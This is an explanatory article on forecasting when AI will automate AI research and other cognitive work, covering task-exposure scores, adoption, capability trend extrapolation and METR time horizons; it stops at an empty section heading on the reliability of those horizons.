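# Forecasting when AI research will be automated and how fast automation will spread through the economy

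## What is being forecast, and the steps from AI ability to economic change

Forecasts of AI automation estimate when AI will take over work that people now do, and how that will affect output, wages and jobs. Two events get most of the attention. One is AI taking over AI research, with AI systems designing, coding and testing the next AI systems. The other is AI taking over a given share of cognitive work across a whole economy, meaning the work of managers, professionals, sales staff and office staff. The timing of the first affects the timing of the second, because faster research would give every other industry more capable AI sooner.

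Estimates of AI's economic effect vary widely. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, whose median forecast was that US gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything the country produces) would grow about 2.5% a year up to 2030. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the AI company Anthropic, modelled an extreme case in which growth reaches 15% a year by 2030. At that rate an economy doubles in about five years, compared with 28 years at 2.5%.

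Part of this gap comes from how each group states its number. The 2.5% is an average over five years, while the 15% is the rate at the end of the period. Averaged over the same five years, the extreme case is a little under 8%, which is still about three times the economists' figure. The economists were also giving their best guess about the actual future, whereas Korinek and colleagues attach no probability to their scenario. Explaining the remaining threefold difference requires separating several questions that "when will AI automate work?" combines.

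### Four dates for one piece of work

In law firms, for example, an AI system might first become able to review a contract as well as a competent lawyer, and later become cheaper to use than the lawyer. Most firms would hand over the work later still, and the effect on output, wages and jobs may take even longer to appear in national statistics. These steps can be years apart, and a forecast of when one will happen is little help in predicting the others without further assumptions.

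Economists who study AI's abilities usually begin by breaking jobs into tasks. A *task* is a type of work within a job, such as reviewing a contract or taking a patient's history, and each contract reviewed is an *instance* of that task. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* uses the example of a nurse, who checks on patients, draws blood, triages new arrivals, charts vital signs and orders supplies. AI might do the charting and ordering, but it can't bathe a patient. *Exposure* is the share of a job's or an economy's tasks that AI could do or substantially speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. If AI could do or substantially speed up four of a nurse's ten equally weighted tasks, her exposure would be 40%.

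AI can *automate* a task, doing it in place of the worker, as when software orders the ward's supplies. It can also *augment* a worker who still does the task, as when the nurse corrects discharge instructions that AI has drafted. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, a given cost saving raises productivity by the same amount either way, but automation also shifts the payment for the task from workers to the owners of capital, meaning machines, buildings and software.

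In the same model, each instance of a task goes to whichever is cheaper, labour or capital. The comparison depends on the cost of the finished work, including any human checking. Suppose a lawyer charges $200 an hour and takes two hours to review a contract, so a review costs $400. If AI produces a review for $20 and the lawyer spends an hour checking it, the total is $220 and the firm saves money. If the checking takes the full two hours, the total is $420 and the firm loses money by using AI. Heavy demand for AI may also raise the cost of the equipment it runs on, which in close cases would make the worker cheaper again.

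Forecasts differ in whether they include cost in the definition of an ability. Karger and colleagues told respondents to count an ability as achieved only if an AI system could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today, so their date for an ability includes the time AI needs to become that cheap. A test that records only whether a model can complete the work will tend to give an earlier date for what sounds like the same achievement.

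*Adoption*, also called diffusion, is the share of the tasks AI can do that firms actually use it for. If AI could review contracts at a hundred law firms of equal size and forty of them use it for that, adoption is 40%. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) write in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that "automatability does not imply automation." People may keep doing research that AI could do, because diffusion is slow or because regulation requires them to. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can deploy a new ability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many use it, for how long and for what. Their example is the "thinking" models in ChatGPT, which fewer than 1% of users used on any given day almost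 a year after release. That figure is now old, but the distinction still holds.

Multiplying exposure by adoption gives the share of work in which AI has a part. In the middle scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI affects 30% of the economy's tasks at the start of 2030 (exposure) and firms use it for 40% of the instances of those tasks (adoption), so AI has a part in 12% of all task instances. Headlines about this economy could accurately give either 30% or 12% as the share of work AI affects.

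### From use to output, wages and jobs

Two more terms apply once firms are using AI. *Total factor productivity* is output per unit of labour and capital combined. A bakery raises its total factor productivity by 5% if it bakes 5% more loaves with the same staff and ovens, but not if it bakes more only because it hired another baker and bought another oven. The *labour share* is the part of income that goes to workers, currently about 60 cents of each dollar in the United States. It can fall while pay rises. If total income grows from $100 to $130 and the labour share falls from 60% to 50%, workers' income still rises from $60 to $65.

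Much of the disagreement over AI and growth is about the values of a few *elasticities*. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one percent change in another, with everything else held constant. If a delivery firm with 1% more vans delivers 0.6% more parcels, the elasticity of parcels with respect to vans is 0.6. If *Y* = *X*^*a*, the elasticity of *Y* with respect to *X* is the exponent *a*.

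*Complements* are inputs or tasks that need one another, so the scarcest limits the total. A kitchen with ten cooks and one stove serves about as many meals as the stove allows. *Substitutes* can replace each other, as a gas stove can replace an electric one. Economists measure this difference with the elasticity of substitution, which is how readily buyers switch between two things when their relative prices change. A value below 1 means they are complements. Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity between tasks at 0.5, but acknowledge that published estimates range from below 1 to above 1.

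Whether a forecaster treats tasks as complements or substitutes greatly affects the growth they predict. If AI makes drafting legal papers almost free but court hearings take as long as ever, hearings will limit how quickly lawsuits finish and make up a growing share of their cost. Further improvements in drafting will then add little. A forecaster who treats tasks as complements will predict modest growth from automating half of them, because the other half limits total output, while one who treats them as substitutes will predict much more growth from the same AI.

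### What AI can do as of December 2026

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures ability by *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers abilities that matter for AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. They do worse where the work calls for judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff found none of the results useful. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026)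 cites Anthropic's figures that AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026, and that the share of research and development work AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. The paper also notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

### Why AI research is a special case

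AI research is cognitive work, so the same questions about ability, cost and adoption apply to it as to contract review. But Chan and colleagues think AI may automate it before most other work. Researchers do it almost entirely on computers, it has many clear measures of success, and the company that automates it gains a major advantage over its rivals. AI companies also have unmatched records of how their own staff work. The adoption step is also short, because a company that builds an improved model can use it in its own research almost at once.

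What the automated work produces matters even more. Automating contract review makes contract reviews cheaper, while automating AI research produces better AI, which can then do more AI research. Cunningham and colleagues describe this loop in terms of *algorithmic efficiency*, or how little computing power developers need to train a model to a given level of ability. Greater efficiency yields more capable models, which help find the next gain in efficiency.

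Such a loop would move some dates more than others. More capable models bring forward the date when AI can do a task, and software that needs less computing power brings forward the date when AI is cheaper than a worker. Neither changes a hospital's liability rules or removes the need to retrain its staff, so there is less reason to expect adoption to speed up. Cunningham and colleagues also allow for the possibility that AI gets better at improving algorithms (a *narrow* capability) without getting much better at the wide range of work that makes up the economy (*broad* capabilities). AI research would then speed up, but the dates for the rest of the economy would hardly change.

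It is also unclear which event people are forecasting, because "recursive self-improvement", the usual name for AI improving AI, has no settled meaning. According to a METR research note (2026), some people use it for any feedback from models to better models, some only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and some for improvement with no human involvement. By the first definition, it has already happened. Full automation also does not guarantee acceleration, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues show that progress can still slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI's ability to find them.

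### Gradual spread or rapid change

Narayanan and Kapoor are the best-known advocates of the gradual view. According to Prospect magazine's summary, they compare AI to electricity and expect it to take decades, not months, to transform most fields. Factory owners who bought electric motors gained little until they had rearranged their buildings and work around them, which took a generation. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the path to economic change into four stages: new methods, products that use them, early adoption, and adaptation. Adaptation is the hardest to speed up because it often requires whole institutions to change together. American air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the evident drawbacks.

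Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so a new model's success or failure is poor evidence for or against their view. Some economists reach a similar conclusion from studying innovation. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, describe work by Ben Jones in which physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption limit the speed of innovation even when machine intelligence is unlimited.

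People who expect rapid change start from the prospect of AI doing the research that improves AI. Chan and colleagues, a group of more than twenty that includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, calculate that once AI reaches expert level in AI research at today's running costs, a single leading company's computers could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while such companies now employ thousands. Years of advances might then take months, and past technologies would be a poor guide, because none of them did so much of the work of producing its own successor. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a letter saying AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did and in far less time, as ABC News reported in *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026).

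Each camp concedes part of the other's case. Chan and colleagues accept that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI cannot remove outside bottlenecks by improving its own design, but they grant in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if self-improvement arrives. Both camps could be right for some years, with AI doing most AI research while growth statistics barely move, because the history of electricity is evidence about adoption and AI's record in the laboratory is evidence about ability. Anthropic says the 15% case would probably require both self-improving AI and quick adoption. Anton Korinek, quoted in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), expects the next year or two to show how fast capabilities grow, how fast they spread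 and how much productivity they add.

### The order of the steps

A forecaster who wants to get from AI ability to economic change works roughly in this order:

1. Score the tasks in each job for whether AI could do them or speed them up, which gives exposure.
2. Project the trend in AI capabilities to the date when harder tasks come within reach.
3. Ask experts for dates and probabilities, especially where no trend exists to project.
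4. Estimate how fast firms will adopt AI for the tasks it can do at a competitive cost.
5. Calculate what that use does to output, wages and jobs, given how far tasks are complements.
6. Model the loop in which AI speeds up AI research, and revise the dates from the second step if the loop is strong.
7. Test the result for abrupt change, by checking whether a small shift in one assumption turns a gradual path into a sudden one.

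## Scoring which tasks AI could do

Exposure scores start from a list of what people do at work. Most researchers use O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Labour analysts wrote its first entries, and regular surveys of workers and experts keep them up to date. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) used an edition that lists 19,265 tasks across 1,016 occupations. An acute care nurse's tasks include setting up ventilators and catheters, and an online merchant's include e-mailing customers to confirm their orders.

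To turn the list into a number, a researcher writes a rule for what counts as exposed and has people or an AI model apply it to each task. The researcher then decides how much each task counts within its occupation and takes a weighted average:

exposure of an occupation = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ

Here *s* is a task's score, between 0 and 1, and *w* is its weight. The weights add up to 1. For a whole economy, the researcher averages the occupations' scores, weighting each by its number of workers. If 60 people work in an occupation that scores 0.4 and 40 in one that scores 0.1, the average exposure of all 100 workers is 0.28. Korinek and colleagues use a share of this kind as an input to their economic model.

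The choice of weights can produce odd results. Eloundou and colleagues gave an occupation's core tasks twice the weight of its supplemental ones but otherwise ignored how important each task was, and they acknowledge that barbers came out surprisingly exposed. O\*NET also lists about 2,000 broader activities that several occupations share. Scoring these is quicker than scoring tasks, but a single activity can cover very different work. Carrying out sales or other financial transactions, for example, includes both a casino cashier who cashes cheques in person and an online merchant who works entirely by computer.

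### Scoring whole occupations

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) scored occupations instead of tasks and estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation, which is the best-known number in this field.

Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations by hand, choosing only those they felt most confident about. An occupation got a 1 if they thought computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not. They then took nine O\*NET ratings of what each job requires, covering three kinds of work they expected engineers to struggle to automate: handling objects in awkward or cluttered places, creative work, and work that needs social skill. They fitted a statistical model to the ratings and labels of the 70 occupations and used it to estimate a probability of automation for 702 occupations.

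Frey and Osborne classed occupations with a probability of automation above 0.7 as high-risk, and these employed 47% of US workers. This count includes every worker in an occupation at 0.71 and none in an occupation at 0.69, so the 47% is neither a share of tasks nor an estimate of job losses. They wrote that these occupations were "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", and they did not try to forecast how the mix of occupations would change.

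The result depends heavily on the 70 labels. When Frey and Osborne fitted the model to half of them and tested it on the other half, it scored about 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The nine ratings could therefore reproduce the researchers' opinions, but this isn't evidence that the opinions were right. The American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* points out that the researchers had labelled restaurant servers as not automatable, yet the model gave them a 94% chance of automation. Frey and Osborne wanted the model to correct mistaken labels, but they had been highly confident in this one.

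Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) reached a far lower figure in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, a reply written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They began with Frey and Osborne's probabilities but related them to the tasks that individual workers reported in a survey of adults in 21 countries. People with the same job title often do different tasks, and many in supposedly high-risk occupations spend part of their time on things that are hard to automate, such as dealing with people face to face. They estimated that 9% of US jobs were at high risk. The average across the 21 countries was also 9%, and national figures ranged from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria.

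The fall from 47% to 9% comes mainly from scoring each worker's job instead of each occupation. It does not reflect a different view of the technology, because both studies use the same expert labels. Some of the fall may also be statistical, since a regression's predictions usually lie closer to the average than the figures it was fitted to, which leaves fewer jobs above a high cut-off. A later OECD estimate put the share at 10% for the United States and 14% on average across countries.

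### Matching abilities and patents

Two other designs score occupations without asking experts whether a machine could do them. Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans start from fields in which AI has improved, such as image recognition and translation, and link each field to the human abilities that O\*NET lists, such as memorising or understanding speech. An occupation scores highly if it relies on abilities strongly linked to these fields. They weight each ability by its importance in the job and the level the job requires.

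Michael Webb compares the wording of patents with that of O\*NET tasks. If many AI patents describe diagnosing diseases, occupations whose tasks include diagnosing diseases score highly. Patents are a public record of what inventors were working on, although some patented inventions never work well enough to sell.

Both methods rank occupations by exposure to AI, but neither estimates the share of tasks AI could do. Webb's scores run from 1 to 100, and a score of 60 means that an occupation is more exposed than most, not that AI could do 60% of its tasks. The rankings are useful for comparing occupations, but forecasters can't get the share of the economy's work that AI could do directly from them.

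### Scoring tasks against a language model

Eloundou and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, designed a rule specifically for large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Raters put each task in one of three groups:

- *No exposure:* a language model would not cut the time the task takes by at least half without lowering its quality.
- *Direct exposure:* a language model would do so by itself, through a chat window.
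- *Exposure with added software:* the model alone would not be enough, but software that developers could build on top of it would be.

Work counts as equal in quality if the person receiving it wouldn't notice or care that AI had helped. The researchers set the threshold as high as half partly because they expected real savings to be smaller than the raters estimated.

They then calculated three scores, which differ only in how they count the middle group. Take a job with ten equally weighted tasks, of which two are directly exposed, four are exposed with added software and four are not exposed. It scores 0.2 if only direct exposure counts, 0.4 if the middle group counts half, and 0.6 if it counts in full. The same choice changes the results for the whole US economy:

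| Score | What it counts | Ten-task job | Average occupation, human raters | US workers with about half or more of their tasks exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α (alpha) | Direct exposure only | 0.2 | 14% | 3% |
| β (beta) | Direct exposure plus half of exposure with software | 0.4 | 30% | 19% |
| ζ (zeta) | Direct exposure plus all exposure with software | 0.6 | 46% | 49% |

The paper's most quoted findings use β, which gives half weight to tasks that AI could speed up only with added software. By that score, about 80% of US workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% have at least half. The half weight is a judgement, meant to reflect the extra investment the software would need, and developers had not yet built most of that software. With the same ratings, the 19% would fall to 3% if those tasks got no weight and rise to 49% if they got full weight.

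The raters are another source of uncertainty. Many were contractors who had experience reviewing AI output but did not work in the occupations they rated. Eloundou and colleagues also had GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, rate every task. GPT-4 and the humans agreed about direct exposure on 81% of tasks. But each rated only about 15% of tasks as directly exposed, so they would have agreed on about 75% by chance, mostly on tasks that neither picked. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was only 0.22, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For the widest score, ζ, the correlation was 0.65, but humans rated 15 occupations as fully exposed by that score and GPT-4 rated 86.

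People and the model disagreed most about tasks such as negotiation, where AI would be useful only after several people changed their habits, and tasks such as counselling, where rules or customs call for human judgement. These disagreements are partly about whether people would adopt AI, which a score of technical ability is supposed to exclude.

### Counting recorded use

*Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), a study from Anthropic, combines the β ratings with records of how people use the company's model, Claude, to produce a measure called *observed exposure*. A task counts only if Eloundou and colleagues rated it as exposed, with or without added software, and if people use Claude for it often enough at work. Automation gets full weight and augmentation gets half. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each.

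Suppose the job with ten tasks takes equal time on each and that, in the records, people automate one of the six exposed tasks and use Claude as an assistant on two more. The automated task adds 0.1 to observed exposure and the other two add 0.05 each, for a total of 0.2. The job's β score is 0.4.

The real gaps between theoretical and observed exposure are often wider. In computer and mathematical occupations, Massenkoff and McCrory put theoretical exposure at 94% of tasks and observed exposure at 33%. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%, and data entry keyers reached 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders, scored zero because their tasks hardly appeared in the records. Authorising drug refills, which AI could theoretically speed up for doctors' offices, did not appear at all. Reasons for such gaps include legal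 limits, missing software and the need for a person to check the work.

However, some of the gap comes from limits in the data. The records cover only Claude, so work done with another company's model doesn't count, and Claude's users do an unusual amount of coding. The scores are probably more reliable for comparing occupations than for estimating how much work involves AI. Massenkoff and McCrory tried different definitions of significant use and different weights for automation, and the order of the occupations hardly changed.

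### What the scores leave out

An exposure score does not include a date. Eloundou and colleagues explicitly decline to predict when developers will build the software on which their wider scores depend, or when firms will adopt it.

Most scores also ignore cost. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) included it for computer vision, software that interprets images. The study estimated how accurate a system would need to be for each visual task, what it would cost to build and run, and whether an employer would save money. In one example, a small bakery employs five bakers at $48,000 a year each, who spend about 6% of their time checking the quality of ingredients. Automating those checks would save at most $14,400 a year, far less than a custom vision system would cost. Across the US economy, only 23% of the wages paid for visual tasks AI could do were for tasks that would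 be cheaper to automate. The share for language models is probably higher, because one general model can handle many tasks with little custom work.

The ratings also leave out reliability, since raters judge whether AI could halve the time a task takes, not how often the result would be wrong. Anthropic's *Economic Index* report adjusts for this by weighting each task by Claude's success rate and by the task's importance to the job, which changes how exposed some jobs look. Claude still does well on much of the work of data entry keyers and database architects, among others.

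On the widest measure, a job's score is the share of its tasks that a worker could do with AI in half the time or less. People often misread such scores as the share of the job that will disappear. If a job scores 0.6, all its tasks take equally long, and AI exactly halves the time for six in ten of them, the worker saves 30% of the working day and still has something to do on every task. *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) addresses this by scoring replacement and assistance separately. Its scores cover automation in general, including AI, in 124 countries, and exposure ranges from 3.3% of tasks in South Sudan to 61.6% in China.

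Averaging the tasks also assumes that automating one has no effect on the others. The economist Alex Imas and a co-author question this assumption in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, drawing on a model by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb. In the model, a job's output is the quality of each task multiplied together, so one badly done task spoils the whole output. The quality of each task done by hand rises in proportion to the time the worker spends on it.

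Suppose a job has two tasks, and output is the product of their qualities. A worker who divides the day equally achieves a quality of 1 on each, so output is 1 × 1 = 1. If the firm automates one task at a quality of only 0.6, the worker can spend the whole day on the other and double its quality to 2. Output rises to 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, even though the machine does its task worse than the worker did. Doubling the time spent on a task rarely doubles its quality, so the example overstates the gain. Still, partial automation can make a worker more valuable, whereas a firm that automates both tasks no longer needs the worker.

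Imas and his co-author conclude that jobs with few tasks are at more risk than their average exposure suggests. A long-haul truck driver mostly does one thing, so a firm that automates it saves the whole wage. A management consultant has seven or eight linked tasks, so AI that drafts the slides leaves the consultant more time for clients. The consultant would still score higher on a typical exposure measure.

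Automation can also affect workers in the same occupation differently. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, modelled the effects of language models automating information processing. In their model, office staff who are best at processing records leave for other occupations and lose pay. Their colleagues who are better with customers stay and earn more, because working with customers becomes a larger part of the job. Freund and Mann therefore read exposure as a sign of "potential for change", which may mean higher or lower pay.

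### How well scores have predicted job changes

Frey and Osborne's scores have been tested over the longest period. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, compared them with US employment from 2013 to 2021 in *Oops, the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022). It reported that employment grew by 16.4% for insurance underwriters, the occupation it listed as most at risk, and fell by 8.9% for recreational therapists, the occupation least at risk. Across all occupations, higher risk scores were only weakly correlated with job losses (0.26).

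In the OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation*, Georgieff and Milanez (2021) found a clearer pattern across 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. Employment grew by 6% in high-risk jobs and by 18% in low-risk ones. The risk scores helped to predict which jobs would grow more slowly, but on average a high score did not mean that employment would fall. Every country gained jobs overall, and countries with more jobs at risk did not have slower employment growth.

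Tests of the newer scores have given mixed results. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) combined the ratings from *GPTs are GPTs* with US payroll records. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by about 14% relative to the least exposed. The study controlled for shocks that affected all of a firm's workers alike, such as a rise in interest rates. For older workers, the differences were much smaller and not statistically significant.

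Massenkoff and McCrory looked at unemployment instead. They found that the gap in unemployment between the most exposed quarter of workers and those with no observed exposure had hardly changed since late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their method would detect a change of about one percentage point. They also found that workers aged 22 to 25 were starting new jobs in exposed occupations at a rate about 14% lower than in 2022, although this result was barely statistically significant. The two studies can both be right, because a young person who doesn't get a first job in an exposed occupation may stay in education or take other work, and so not count as unemployed.

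Occupations with higher observed exposure also have slightly lower official US forecasts of job growth from 2024 to 2034. The growth forecast is 0.6 points lower for each extra 10 percentage points of observed exposure, while β shows no relationship with it. This is weak support, since both forecasts could be wrong even though they agree.

The choice of score may affect such results. Most studies use only one, so in *AI and Jobs* (2025) the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation, ran its tests with five measures from four papers. Even a result that holds across measures is hard to interpret. If an exposed occupation keeps growing, the raters may have overestimated AI, firms may not have adopted it, or lower prices may have brought in enough new customers to keep everyone busy. Employment figures alone cannot show which explanation is correct. Records of use help show whether firms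 have adopted AI, which is the main advantage of observed exposure over the older scores.

### How ratings date

Raters can only judge the technology they know or can imagine. In 2013, Frey and Osborne used dishwashing as an example of a job that is easier to automate than public relations because it needs little social skill. Ten years later, human raters for *GPTs are GPTs* gave public relations specialists a β score of 81%, among the highest of any occupation, and found no exposed tasks for dishwashers. The results differ partly because Frey and Osborne included robots, while the later study covered only language models and software built on them. But Frey and Osborne had also expected creative and social work to resist automation for a decade or two, and by 2023 raters thought AI could at least halve the time needed for much of it.

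The 2023 ratings are also out of date. The instructions described a model that could take in only 2,000 words at a time and knew nothing from the past year unless the user supplied it. Summarising a longer document or looking up a current fact therefore counted as exposure with added software, but AI products now do both as standard. If all four of the middle tasks in the ten-task job moved into the direct group for this reason, its α score would rise from 0.2 to 0.6 even though the job itself had not changed.

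One remedy is to repeat the scoring as models improve. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, Dominski and Lee (2025) had newer models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assess the tasks, and built a score that changes with AI's capabilities. Those models are now well behind the best available.

Recorded use is more current than the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, but Massenkoff and McCrory still use those ratings to decide which tasks can count toward their score. About 3% of the Claude use they recorded was for tasks rated as not exposed. Their score would leave those tasks out however common such use became, and they suggest updating the ratings.

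## Projecting capability trends to a date

A forecaster needs test results from several generations of AI on the same kind of work to project a date. The forecaster fits a curve to the results, chooses the success rate that counts as being able to do the work, and extends the curve until it reaches that rate. Forecasters who agree on the test results can still arrive at dates years apart because they choose different curves or require different success rates.

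A success rate can't rise above 100%, so researchers usually extend it in *log-odds* and not in a straight line. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm:

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A success rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has 2.2 and 99% has 4.6. Going from 90% to 99% is therefore a slightly bigger step in log-odds than going from 50% to 90%. If log-odds rise by the same amount each year, the success rate follows an S-shaped curve, rising fastest around 50% and slowly near 100%.

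### Testing thousands of workplace tasks

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), tested 41 language models released between June 2023 and August 2025 on tasks from O\*NET. GPT-4 first picked out the 63% of tasks on which it estimated that a language model would save at least 10% of a worker's time. GPT-5 then wrote short, realistic instances of these tasks, each containing all the information needed to do the work. The July 2026 version covers 12,078 instances of 6,648 tasks.

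People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated answers from five models for each task instance, without knowing that AI had written them. They gave more than 60,000 ratings on a scale from 1 to 9, based on how a manager would view the work. A 7 meant that the answer was usable without edits and met the minimum requirements, an 8 meant that it matched an average worker's, and a 9 meant that it was better than an average worker's. Across all models and tasks, 60% of answers scored at least 7, about 50% at least 8, and 27% scored 9.

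The researchers then fitted this equation to the results of the best models from each period:

log-odds of success = *α* + *δR* + *β* log₁₀*T*

*R* is the model's release date and *T* is the time a person needs for the task. The coefficient *δ* measures how fast models improve, and *β* measures how success changes as tasks get longer. Across all 41 models, *β* was only −0.27, so a 60% success rate falls to about 53% on tasks that take a person ten times as long. In about half of the job families, success did not fall measurably with task length.

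On tasks of about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Newer models improved by a similar amount on short and long tasks, whereas larger models beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks. Success rates by field ranged from 50% on legal tasks to 69% on the text-based parts of installation, maintenance and repair.

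Mertens and colleagues project that, if the trend continues, success rates on most of these tasks will reach 88% to 97% by 2030, depending on task length. The range is 85% to 96% for work as good as an average worker's, and 78% to 91% for better work. They call these upper bounds, because growth in computing power may slow. But the newest model they tested dates from August 2025, so the projections would be too low if progress has sped up since.

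The tests also left out much of what makes office work difficult. Models got the necessary information in the prompt and wrote at most 700 words, so they never had to find a missing file, use other software or ask a client follow-up questions.

### How the curve and the success rate change the date

The rise from 60% to 70% in five quarters is enough for a rough forecast. In log-odds, success rose by 0.44, from 0.41 to 0.85, or about 0.35 a year. Going from 70% to 90% requires a gain of 1.35, which would take 3.8 years at that pace, until around the middle of 2029. Going from 70% to 99% requires a gain of 3.75, which would take 10.6 years, until 2036.

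Other curves through the same two points give different dates:

| Assumption after the third quarter of 2025 | 90% success | 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| Success rises 8 percentage points a year (straight line) | Early 2028 | Spring 2029 |
| Log-odds rise 0.35 a year | Mid-2029 | 2036 |
| The failure rate falls by a quarter every five quarters | 2030 | 2040 |

The straight line is the least believable at high success rates, since it passes 100% within two months of reaching 99%. The other two curves give about 92% and 89% at the start of 2030, but they reach 99% four years apart. Results between 60% and 70% can't show which curve is right.

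The log-odds forecast for 2030 falls within Mertens and colleagues' range of 88% to 97%. They also tried a different S-shaped curve and got similar results for 2030. They suggest that AI could achieve near-perfect success at average-worker quality by 2035, but with much more uncertainty.

Small errors in the starting figures also change the projected dates. If success had risen to 72% instead of 70%, the log-odds method would give 90% in mid-2028 and 99% in early 2034. Slightly stricter raters could account for that two-point difference, which moves the 99% date by about two years.

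The required success rate has an even larger effect. In the log-odds example, raising it from 90% to 99% delays the date by about seven years. The rate required depends on the work. A marketing team that picks the best of several drafts may accept 70%, while a hospital that wants AI to order drugs without a check would need far more than 99%.

### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR applies it to software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks.

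METR pays skilled professionals to do each task as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times, an average that is less affected by a single very slow attempt. For some tasks, METR has no reliable times and uses expert estimates. Each model attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve on which the log-odds of success fall as the logarithm of task length rises. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works, and models that succeed usually finish several times faster than people.

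In early 2025 the best models had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, and Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later models did much better. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these figures from METR's data file as of October 2026:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
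| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

The same data give a doubling time of 129 days for models released since 2023. METR's November update, which put the best models' time horizon at about a working week, uses a new task set that includes longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal reports that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months on this set.

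To get a date, a forecaster counts the doublings in task length left before a milestone. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of how AI coding affects the software business, uses milestones of a workday (8 hours), a workweek (40), a workmonth (167) and a workyear (2,000). Going from 40 hours to 167 takes about two doublings, and from 40 to 2,000 takes 5.6. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026 and doubling every 129 days, models would reach a workmonth in August 2027 and a workyear in November 2028. METR (2026) puts the doubling time at about 196 days when it fits the trend from 2019 onward. At that pace, models would reach a workmonth at the end of 2027 and a workyear in late 2029. Some forecasters then use such dates to estimate when AI could automate AI research.

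Requiring 80% success instead of 50% makes the horizon of recent models four to ten times shorter. At the faster doubling time, this delays every milestone by 8 to 14 months. For Claude Mythos Preview, the fitted curve would give a 99% horizon of about three and a half minutes. At the same doubling time, models would succeed at a task 99% of the time nearly three years after they first succeeded half the time. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

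### How reliable the horizons are

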